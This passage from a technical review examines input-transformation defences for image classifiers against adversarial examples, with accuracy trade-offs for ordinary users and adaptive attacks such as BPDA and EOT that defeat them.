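Their main tests used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which classifies 76% of unattacked photographs correctly. Again the attacker had the weights but didn't know about the transformation. With an ordinary network, total-variation minimisation and quilting each gave 30% to 40% accuracy under attack. The researchers then retrained the network on transformed images and gave the attacker the new weights. With total-variation minimisation, accuracy was 66.3% on unattacked images and 31% to 48% under four attacks. With quilting, it was 69.7% on unattacked images and 31% to 40% under attack. Rounding to 3 bits and JPEG at quality 75 were weak defences here, probably because an attack computed on a network trained on rounded images already relies on changes that survive rounding.

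Guo and colleagues compared these results with an adversarially trained network. Under DeepFool, another attack that seeks a minimal change, that network's accuracy was 1.8%, against 44.7% for total-variation minimisation. Under the fast gradient sign method, which had been used in its training, the network did better, with 69% against 31%. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of the other defence.

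### Random transformations

A fixed filter gives an attacker one function to study. Xie and colleagues instead draw a new transformation for every query, without retraining the classifier. They resize a 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, filling the rest with black. An image resized to s pixels has (332 − s)² possible positions, and adding these up over all sizes gives 12,528 combinations of size and position.

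They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every network in the study had classified correctly, so benign accuracy starts at 100%. The random step lowered it to between 97.3% and 99.3%. For Inception-v3, the results under attack depended heavily on what the attacker did:

| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker targets 21 patterns at once |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 62.9% |
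| DeepFool | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, 10/255 | 52.4% | 32.8% |

The attacker in the last column knew the range of possible sizes and positions but not which would be drawn. Attacking those 21 patterns, fewer than 0.2% of the total, cut accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by about a third. Xie and colleagues argued that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once was computationally impossible. The result suggests that an attacker doesn't need to, because a perturbation that works on a few well-spread patterns also works on many of the others.

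Moving an image's pixels does more to undo an attack than changing their colour. Brightening an image leaves every part of the perturbation where the attacker put it. When the researchers randomly varied the brightness instead of the position, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 34.5%, with the attacker unaware of the change.

Cropping moves the perturbation further and also magnifies it. Guo and colleagues cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels, each 16% of the picture, from every 224-pixel image. They enlarged the squares to full size and averaged the network's predictions. With this defence, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly, more than with any of the filters they tried, though the attacker again didn't know about the defence. They suggest that cropping did well partly because the network was trained on random crops.

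Random noise can also fix a weakness of rounding. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) add noise to every pixel before reducing the colour levels. In the 8-level example, suppose the noise is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.071 and 0.071, half the gap between levels. A pixel at 0.49 now rounds up 43% of the time and one at 0.52 rounds up 64% of the time, so the attacker can no longer rely on a particular pixel crossing the boundary. They found that this worked better than plain rounding against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, with little loss of benign accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge defeated this defence, random cropping, and a third defence that takes a vote among random points near the input.

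*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) took randomness much further with a defence called BaRT. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the defender picks k of 25 transformations and draws random settings for each. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, greyscale conversion and changes of colour space among them. There are about 6.4 million possible sequences of five transformations and about 12 trillion of ten, before counting the settings. Each transformation is a weak defence alone, but the designers hoped the combination would be strong.

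Unlike most early work, the BaRT experiments included an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker averaged gradients over up to 40 random draws at each step and substituted an approximate gradient where a transformation had none. NVIDIA puts BaRT's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 57.1%, a 24-fold improvement on earlier defences. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five highest scores. The ratio is high in large part because the earlier defences scored only about 2.4%. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that random transformations of this kind are flawed as a defence.

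### One draw or many?

Suppose a model classifies an attacked image correctly on 70% of random draws of the transformation and picks the same wrong class on the rest. A majority vote over 11 draws is then right 92% of the time. If the model is correct on only 40% of draws, the same vote is right just 25% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when the transformation already breaks the attack on most draws, and lowers it otherwise.

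Suppose an attack on the toy model leaves the score at −0.1, barely on the wrong side, and the defender adds random noise of typical size 0.03 to each of the 100 values. The noise shifts the score by about 0.3 in either direction, so a single draw gives the right answer about 37% of the time, and a vote over many draws will almost always give the wrong one. Noise can't change the majority answer when the model's boundary is flat. The wrong answer has to occupy a small pocket, with the right answer on most sides, so that most random steps lead out.

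A single draw has a different weakness, because an attacker can submit the same image again. If each draw has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer in three tries is 66%. Averaging also did well in a 2017 public competition, where Xie and colleagues combined their defence with an adversarially trained network and averaged the network's scores over 30 patterns for each image. Their entry scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second out of 107. The same network without the random step scored 0.773.

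### Lining up shifted copies

Most random defences combine the model's final answers. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead combines features from shifted copies of the image partway through the network. The method shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 when d = 3. Each copy passes through the network to a chosen layer, whose output is a grid of features describing different parts of the picture. The method then shifts each grid back so that the same parts of the picture line up, averages the grids, and sends the result through the remaining layers once. It needs no training but requires access to the network's internals. The version tested in the paper uses every shift, so it isn't random, despite its name.

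Lining up the grids should preserve the picture's features, because they agree from copy to copy, while the effects of the perturbation partly cancel. If those effects were unrelated, averaging N copies would shrink them to 1/√N of their size, or a seventh for 49 copies. With an average correlation of ρ between equally large effects, the factor is

√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N).

Lao and colleagues measured correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 at different layers of an image network, under an attack that took the shifts into account. For 49 copies, the formula then gives between about a third and two-thirds of the original size. This is a useful reduction, but much less than the reduction to a seventh that the formula gives with no correlation.

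The gains on CIFAR-10 are similarly moderate. The researchers tested an adversarially trained network against attacks with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Benign accuracy was 85.0% without the defence and 84.9% with it. Under 100-step PGD, the defence raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% when the attacker was unaware of it, and to 52.4% when the attacker knew every shift and used the gradients from all of them. Under AutoAttack, it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 49.8% with an unaware attacker. The researchers report no AutoAttack figure for an informed attacker.

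They also argue that an informed attack is impractical on standard hardware because it needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized photograph. But a single data-centre graphics card has several times that much, and an attacker could save memory by processing the shifts in smaller groups.

Rotations can replace the shifts but work less well at larger settings. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 at 8/255, the undefended network scored 8.5%, compared with 21.2% using shifts with d = 3 and 15.2% using rotations at the same level. The researchers label their informed attacks as worst-case and don't use that label for these results. Rotating an image requires estimating values between pixels, which adds errors, and the features line up less closely afterwards. Averaging at a middle layer also worked better than averaging near the end, reaching 24.9% at the best layer. It saves computation too,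 because only the early layers have to run 49 times.

### Moving the image toward each class

*Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) presents CODIP, a method that relies on the fact that an attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Turning it into a convincing cat should therefore take less change than turning it into a convincing horse, even if the classifier labels it a horse.

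For each class i, the defender starts with a correction T of zero and takes 30 steps that reduce

loss(f(x + T), i) + γ‖T‖².

The first term pulls the image toward class i, and the second keeps it near the query. All steps have the same length, but the final distances differ because once the image convincingly belongs to the class, the first term fades and the second draws it back toward the query. The defender uses the transformed images only to measure these distances and returns the class with the smallest ‖T‖, whereas f(t(x)) classifies the transformed image directly.

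This works only if following the gradient toward "cat" adds something that looks like a cat. Adversarially trained networks tend to have this property and ordinary ones don't, so CODIP supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it. CODIP is also slow, because ten classes and 30 steps require 300 forward and backward passes. One CIFAR-10 network took 144 times as long per image as without CODIP. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the researchers tried only the 20 that the classifier rated most likely, and this still took 133 times as long.

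CODIP helps most against attacks that the network was not trained to resist. One CIFAR-10 network was trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. The figures below show how much several query-time defences helped it when AutoAttack instead used max-norm changes of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 29.0% |
| Random noise with averaging | 89.4% | 30.8% |
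| Averaging over altered copies of the image | 91.0% | 36.4% |
| CODIP | 87.4% | 51.7% |

Adding noise helped little, and Blau and colleagues think this is because the network never trained on noisy images. CODIP's gain was smaller against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, the kind the network had trained on, going from 69.2% to 78.7%.

In all these tests the attacker targeted the bare classifier and ignored the defence, on the grounds that attacking the defence was computationally impossible. The 51.7% is therefore a result against an unaware attacker. On ImageNet, CODIP added only one or two percentage points against attacks transferred from other models. An earlier version, *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, notes that the shortcut of trying only the most likely classes fails if an attacker pushes the true class out of that shortlist, because the defence then can't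 return it. The researchers designed an attack that pushes the true class out in this way.

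## How much accuracy do ordinary users lose?

The loss ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than half of the model's correct answers. It depends on how strongly the defence alters the input and whether the model was trained on altered inputs.

### Lost detail and unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls for two reasons. First, a transformation discards detail the model uses. Cropping a 32×32-pixel picture to 14×14, for example, keeps less than a fifth of its area. Second, the altered picture looks unlike the pictures the model trained on, so the model can misclassify it even when the necessary detail remains.

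Fine-tuning on altered pictures removes the unfamiliarity but can't bring back lost detail, so the accuracy it recovers shows roughly how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity. Gao and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, with a typical size of 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A network that hadn't been trained on noisy pictures classified 14.7% of them correctly, not much better than guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy pictures raised accuracy to 77.9%, so most of the loss at that strength came from unfamiliarity. With noise of 1.00, training raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 56.7%, presumably because noise that large hides most of the picture.

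### Measured losses

Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues measured the loss at many strengths in *Closing the Gap* (2023), using networks not trained on altered pictures. In their noise tests, the attacker saw only labels and could send 20,000 queries per CIFAR-10 picture or 40,000 per ImageNet photograph. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Typical size of the noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
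|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 47% | 60% / 15% | 81% / 97% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 53% | 58% / 26% | 80% / 97% |
| 0.05 | 82% / 71% | 46% / 46% | 76% / 91% |
| 0.07 | 65% / 60% | 37% / 37% | 74% / 85% |
| 0.10 | 36% / 33% | 27% / 37% | 68% / 79% |

The robust accuracy figures come from 100 pictures per dataset that the undefended model had classified correctly, so each figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

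On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.05 lowered benign accuracy by 13 points and raised robust accuracy by 24. Doubling the noise brought both below their undefended levels, because the model then misclassified most images even without an attack. On ImageNet, the attack had little effect even without the defence, and noise lowered both accuracies. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the drops to the larger images and greater number of classes, which make it easier for noise to change a label.

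Stronger cropping and compression also reduce accuracy more. Cropping CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels to 29 lowered benign accuracy from 95% to 91%, and cropping to 18 pixels lowered it to 38%. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 92% at quality 85, 85% at quality 50 and 48% at quality 10. On ImageNet, even compression at quality 75, which most people would struggle to notice, lowered accuracy from 81% to 76%.

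Very light noise reduces accuracy much less. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset, so the ImageNet drop amounts to two fewer images classified correctly.

Their own defence alters the returned scores rather than the input and keeps the top class the same, so it does not reduce top-class accuracy. However, it makes the scores less faithful. On ImageNet, the changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.11 for the light noise. This affects users who rely on the confidence score, for example to decide which cases a person should check.

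### Noise and two bell curves

Gao and colleagues show with a small example how a random defence can appear to add robustness while making the classifier worse. Each input is a single number x. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and follow a normal distribution centred at −1. The other half belong to class +1 and follow one centred at +1. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to ε toward the other class.

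In this four-stage example, ε = 0.5 and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

With no defence, the model correctly classifies an input from class +1 if it lies above 0, which has probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. Under attack, the input must lie above 0.5, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. By symmetry, the probabilities are the same for class −1. So 69.1 / 84.1 = 82.2% of the inputs classified correctly without an attack are still classified correctly under attack.

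**Noise added.** The defence replaces x with x + θ, where θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance σ². The mean of 1 pushes every input to the right, which stands for the way a real transformation makes inputs unfamiliar. With σ = 1, the two bell curves now have centres at 0 and 2 and a variance of 2. The classifier still splits them at 0, so it gets half of class −1 right and Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of class +1, or 71.1% overall. Under attack, the figure is

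½ [Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] = 60.9%.

A classifier retrained on noisy inputs learns to split at 1, halfway between the new centres. Benign accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and accuracy under attack rises to Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%.

If the defender takes a majority vote over many draws of θ, ordinary users lose no accuracy. The noisy input lands above 1 more often than below it exactly when x is positive, so the vote gives the sign of x, just as the original classifier does.

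| Stage | Benign accuracy | Correct answers that survive attack | All inputs both correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues use the term "robust accuracy" for the middle column, which counts only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. Adding noise raises this figure from 82.2% to 85.7%, even though it reduces the number of correct answers. Out of 1,000 inputs, the undefended classifier gets 841 right and keeps 691 under attack, while the noisy one gets 711 right and keeps 609. Robust accuracy rises because the noise already causes errors on many of the borderline inputs that the attack would have flipped. The measure excludes those inputs, although the users who submitted them get wrong answers with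 or without an attacker.

The last column has no such gap. By that measure the noise only does harm, because each step that makes the classifier more accurate for ordinary users also makes it more accurate under attack.

### The theorem

Gao and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended classifier gives the same answer as the original. Under their theorem, the robustness the defence provides strictly decreases as the defender increases invariance to recover accuracy.

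The proof makes four assumptions. The defence only adds θ. The classifier outputs the sign of x + θ − k, and training can only move the split point k. The defender takes a majority vote only after moving k, and uses a very large number of draws. Both σ and ε equal 1.

Setting ε to 1 has an odd consequence. The share of inputs both correct and safe is then

½ [Φ((k − 1)/√2) + Φ((1 − k)/√2)] = ½,

whatever the value of k, because the two terms always add up to 1. The survival rate is therefore one half divided by benign accuracy, so it has to fall whenever benign accuracy rises. It goes from 59.4% with no defence to 70.4% with noise, 65.8% after retraining and 59.4% again after the vote, while the number of inputs that withstand the attack never changes. The theorem is correct, but in its own setting the robustness that the defender gives up existed only in the denominator.

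A larger attack does produce a real trade-off. At ε = 2, adding noise raises the share of inputs that are both correct and safe from 15.9% to 28.9%. Retraining then lowers it to 24.0%, and the vote returns it to 15.9%. An attack of that size covers the whole distance between the two centres, so it turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. An attack on a picture of a cat doesn't do that, because a person can still see the cat. But like the ε = 2 attack, image attacks push most inputs across the network's boundary, and random errors can then move some of them back. This may be why noise of 0.05 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47% to 71%. That gain doesn't come from a shrinking denominator, because Zimmer and colleagues tested only pictures that the undefended model classified correctly.

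### Real images

The theorem covers only one-dimensional inputs and a single split point, so the evidence against random transformations of photographs comes from experiments. Gao and colleagues tested up to six of the transformations in BaRT, a defence that applies many random transformations in sequence, against an attacker who knew about the defence. They used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, the transformations greatly reduced benign accuracy and blocked many attacks. After fine-tuning, benign accuracy was above 90%, close to the undefended network's 96.9%, but the attack succeeded almost every time.

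Stopping the fine-tuning early would not have helped. Robustness had already dropped sharply before the network recovered most of its accuracy.

Noise was also tested on CIFAR-10, against an attack meant to make the network classify images as "truck". Each cell shows the result before and after the network was trained on noisy images.

| Typical size of the noise | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
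|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

The network with an attack success rate of 0.0% was right only 10% to 12% of the time. It was probably giving nearly the same answer to every picture, which would make its output hard for an attacker to change. A CIFAR-10 network in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) did this when it was trained without noise and tested with noise of 0.50. It got 98% of one class right and no pictures right in more than three-quarters of the classes.

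Gao and colleagues conclude that these defences work by introducing errors, unlike adversarial training, which makes the model itself more resistant. The BaRT result fits that account well, but the noise result fits it less well because the attack still failed on most pictures at the three higher noise levels after training. The network therefore did not return to an undefended state, as the toy classifier does. This may be partly because training on noise changes the weights and so makes the network slightly more resistant. The rest of the explanation is that ordinary users still lose accuracy, since benign accuracy was only 71.1% at a noise level of 0.50.

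### When is the loss worth accepting?

Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, L the accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary inputs, and G the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, the defence helps when

pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (L + G).

A defence that lowers accuracy by 4 points on clean inputs and raises it by 40 points on attacked inputs improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than 4/44 = 9.1% of inputs. Under the assumptions of Raff and colleagues, this condition reduces to their rule that the lost accuracy must be less than pA.

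Errors rarely all cost the same. If an error on an attacked input does c times as much harm as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

p > L / (L + cG).

With c = 100, the same defence breaks even when 4/4,004 of inputs, or about 0.1%, are attacks. A lender facing such costs could accept the 4-point loss if one input in a thousand were an attack, but a photo-sorting app probably couldn't.

The measured figures for CIFAR-10 are less favourable than a loss of 4 points against a gain of 40. With noise of 0.05, L is 13 points. The gain is 24 points on the 95% of pictures that the model had classified correctly, so G is about 23 points across all pictures. The defence then breaks even when attacks make up 36% of inputs, or about 0.6% if c is 100. On ImageNet, the same noise lowered robust accuracy, so the defence would not be worth using against that attack, however common the attack was.

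An owner who uses this rule has to be careful about what counts as an attack. Someone searching for an adversarial example may send thousands of test queries, and wrong answers to those do no direct harm. If the owner counts them all in p, the defence will look worthwhile even at a service where only a handful of finished attacks matter. G also depends on what the attacker knows. If the owner measures it against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but real attackers adapt, the calculated break-even point will be too low.

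### Voting and fine-tuning

Majority voting can recover some of the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues used 500 draws per prediction in their main experiments. In their toy example, voting recovers all of it, but this depends on having a single split point with one class on each side.

Suppose instead that class A occupies the interval from −1 to 1 and class B everything else. With noise of standard deviation 1, an input at the centre stays inside the interval on 68% of draws, so class A wins the vote. An input at 0.95 stays inside on only 49% of draws, so class A loses. If the standard deviation is 1.5, class A loses even at the centre, and the defended classifier never outputs A.

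Mohapatra and colleagues prove that any bounded class region shrinks in this way once the noise is large enough. The vote can remove a small genuine class in the same way that it removes a small pocket of wrong answers.

The loss therefore falls unevenly. In their CIFAR-10 tests, networks trained and run with noise of 0.12 classified 67% of cats and 92% of cars correctly. With noise of 1.00, they classified only 22% of cats correctly, compared with 68% of ships, the best class at that level. An owner who checks only the average would not notice that the network misclassifies most cats. These networks had already been trained on the noise, so fine-tuning does not necessarily fix the problem.

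Fine-tuning recovers much of the average accuracy, but not all of it, and is fairly quick. On ImageNette, it took Gao and colleagues 15 minutes on a workstation for noise and three hours for six BaRT transformations. On ImageNet, networks trained on noisy photographs scored 67% with noise of 0.25 and 57% with 0.50, while an ordinary network scores 76% on clean photographs.

### Defending only the doubtful queries

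Zimmer and colleagues try to spare ordinary users by leaving most queries alone. The service first runs the model on the unaltered input x. If the highest class probability is at least a threshold τ, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the service transforms the input and runs the model again:

answer = f(x) if the confidence of f on x is at least τ, and f(t(x)) if not.

The defence relies on a difference between the inputs of ordinary users and those of attackers who see only labels. Most genuine pictures get confident answers; on CIFAR-10, 90% of the correctly classified test pictures had a confidence above 0.9. A label-only attacker usually blends two pictures and tests the mixtures to find the boundary between two classes. In one of the paper's examples, a picture classified as a cat with 97.7% confidence gradually turns into one classified as a bird with 96.6%. Where the label changes,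 each class has a probability of about 44%. Two tied classes can't both have a probability above one half, so the search always passes through inputs that trigger the defence.

Most users then need only one run of the model, and the accuracy loss falls on pictures the model was already unsure about. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and the share of queries that must be attacks for each defence to break even, if all errors count equally. The noise and JPEG rows use different attacks, against which the undefended model scored 47% and 21% respectively.

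| Defence | When it acts | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.05 | Always | 82% | 71% | 36% |
| Noise of 0.05 | Confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% | 8% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | Always | 92% | 73% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | Confidence below 0.97 | 92% | 83% | 5% |

With noise, the threshold restores 12 points of accuracy for ordinary users and lowers robustness by 12 points, which is a good trade whenever most inputs are not attacks. The break-even shares are approximate because the accuracies are rounded to whole points, so a reported loss of 1 point could be nearly 2.

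Robust accuracy depends more on the choice of threshold than it should. With noise of 0.05, thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave robust accuracies of 47%, 59% and 54%, and the result at 0.7 was no better than with no defence. With JPEG at quality 85, the same thresholds gave 40%, 67% and 44%. Nothing about the method explains the peak at 0.8, and with only 100 pictures per test, much of the peak is probably chance. An owner who picks the best threshold from such results will overestimate the protection.

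Some headline comparisons also favor the proposed defense. Zimmer and colleagues report gaining 29 points of benign accuracy while losing one point of robustness, but their baseline is constant noise of 0.07, which scored 65% on benign accuracy and 60% on robustness. Constant noise of 0.05 was better on both measures.

The comparison with adversarial training is mixed. At a benign accuracy of about 91%, an adversarially trained network kept 83% robust accuracy against the attack used in the noise tests, while random cropping with a threshold kept 43%. Against the attack used in the JPEG tests, JPEG compression with a threshold kept 84%, while the adversarially trained network kept 76%.

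The method also helps less where the model is often unsure. On CIFAR-100, noise of 0.05 lowered benign accuracy from 60% to 46%, and a threshold of 0.8 recovered only half of that loss. More seriously, the defence treats confident answers as safe. It hinders the search for an adversarial example, but it leaves unchanged any example prepared elsewhere that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

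### Different answers to the same picture

A random defence can give a user different answers to the same query. In the toy example, after retraining but without a vote, two submissions of the same input get different answers about 25% of the time. Benign accuracy doesn't measure this inconsistency, because a score of 90% could mean either that nine pictures in ten always get the right answer or that every picture gets the right answer nine times in ten.

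Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that errors accumulate over repeated queries. If a model classifies a picture correctly on 90% of random draws, it will get ten correct answers in a row only 35% of the time. This is awkward for a customer who appeals a decision or an auditor who tries to reproduce it.

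Voting over more draws makes such disagreements rarer but doesn't rule them out. Lucas and colleagues remove them by resetting the random number generator to the same starting value before every prediction, so the same picture always gets the same noise. The expected benign accuracy doesn't change, but a user whose picture fails with that noise now gets the same wrong answer every time.

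## Does the protection survive an attacker who knows about it?

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far assume an attacker who doesn't know about the transformation. When researchers gave the attacker that knowledge, nearly every defence lost most of its protection, and several lost all of it. Many had looked strong only because they made the model's gradient useless to an attacker. Inputs that fool the model still existed within the perturbation budget.

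### Hidden gradients

Rounding shows how this happens. The 8-level filter turns pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 into the same value, 0.571. Because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, the gradient through the filter is zero at almost every value. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient doesn't move the pixel, although an attacker who guessed the right direction would still succeed.

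Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace such failures to three causes. An operation like rounding can make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. A random transformation makes the gradient random too, so the direction computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. A purifier that runs a long loop can make the gradient vanish or explode, because the backward pass multiplies many factors.

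**BPDA.** Backward pass differentiable approximation handles transformations that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real transformation on the forward pass and replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function that has a similar output. Most filters return an image close to the one they receive, so the simplest substitute is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. This gives

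gradient of f(t(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point t(x).

In the toy model, this recovers the sign of every weight. Suppose the attacker moves all 100 values by 0.03 and the defender then rounds them to 8 levels. If the values are evenly spread, rounding doesn't alter the average change, so the score still falls by about 3, give or take 0.6, and the answer flips. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

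**EOT.** Expectation over transformation handles randomness. The attacker can't know which transformation the service will draw, but can look for a perturbation that works on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) × [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₘ(x))],

where E is the average over the defender's random choices, and t₁ to tₘ are m transformations that the attacker draws afresh at each step. In practice the attacker applies this to the loss. An attack with k steps computes k × m gradients.

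If the gradient for one pixel averages 0.1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single draw has the right sign only 60% of the time. Averaging 30 draws raises that to 91%. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA when a transformation is both random and impossible to differentiate.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these tools on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued that all nine defences worked against white-box attackers, but had not proved it mathematically. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

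The six included Guo and colleagues' defences, which used cropping, rounding, JPEG compression, total variation and quilting. Guo and colleagues had called the attacker's ignorance of the random draws "particularly crucial", but EOT makes that ignorance matter much less. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG, and both against total variation and quilting. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% even for the strongest of these defences, at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

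Random resizing and padding, the defense proposed by Xie and colleagues, also failed. They had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a fixed set of 21 patterns. A perturbation can overfit to a fixed set, so Athalye and colleagues drew a fresh sample at every step, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

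Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, an early generative purifier, from a reported 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. Their attack on Defense-GAN, another generative purifier, succeeded only partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. By comparison, the standard form of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and they could not disprove its designers' claims.

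They also list symptoms of hidden gradients that a designer can check for:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, had the second symptom. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack, but attacks transferred from another model cut this to 67%. BPDA cut it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

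### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020 nearly every new defence was published with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only known techniques. The adaptive attacks in the original papers had failed because their designers applied those techniques badly.

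A small mistake in the adaptive attack made Mixup Inference look more robust than it was. This defence blends the query with other images in a 60 to 40 ratio and averages the model's scores over 15 such blends. On CIFAR-10, the base model alone kept 42.5% accuracy under attack, and the designers reported about 57% with the defence under an adaptive attack. They had averaged several finished perturbations, each from an ineffective attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the base model.

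ME-Net discards a random share of the pixels, rebuilds the picture, and classifies it with a network trained on rebuilt pictures. Its accuracy was 35% under BPDA alone and 15% when the attack also used EOT, averaging over 40 random draws per step. Without the rebuilding step, the classifier still had about 10% accuracy, so most of the remaining protection probably came from its training. Adding adversarial training raised the full defence's accuracy under attack to 32%, but the same kind of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used in ME-Net's adversarial training did not average over the randomness, so the model learned to resist examples that were too weak.

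One of the 13 defences, designed for speech recognition, transcribes the opening of a recording separately and treats a mismatch with the start of the full transcript as a sign of attack. The length of the opening can be random. An attack designed to work when the opening was a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the recording also worked for lengths in between. It fooled the recogniser and the detector every time, changing the audio by a median of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence.

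Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

### Breaking BaRT

BaRT's designers had tested it with both EOT and BPDA, and it held up for three years. The designers could not release their code, so *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reimplemented the defense and tested it on ImageNette. Every attack used EOT, a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps, and the attacks differed only in how they obtained gradients through the transformations.

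| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| BPDA with a trained network for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The original evaluation attacked the defense using networks trained to imitate the transformations, which was the weakest choice. Each network was so small that an output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it could not imitate a crop of a 224-pixel image. An attacker who ignored the transformations on the backward pass did better, and one who differentiated them exactly did better still.

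The researchers then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this type, choosing from 33 transformations and tuning their settings automatically. A standard EOT attack cut its accuracy on ImageNette from 89.0% to 70.8%, while the researchers' own attack cut it to 6.3%. Their attack averages the model's scores over ten draws and then widens the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct class's score, which gives a steadier gradient than averaging the losses. It also gives more weight to the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections and carries momentum from earlier steps. Without the momentum, accuracy fell only to 51%.

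Accuracy under AutoAttack was 85.5%. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an input once the model misclassifies it. That is sensible for a fixed model, but a randomized model may classify the same input correctly the next time it runs.

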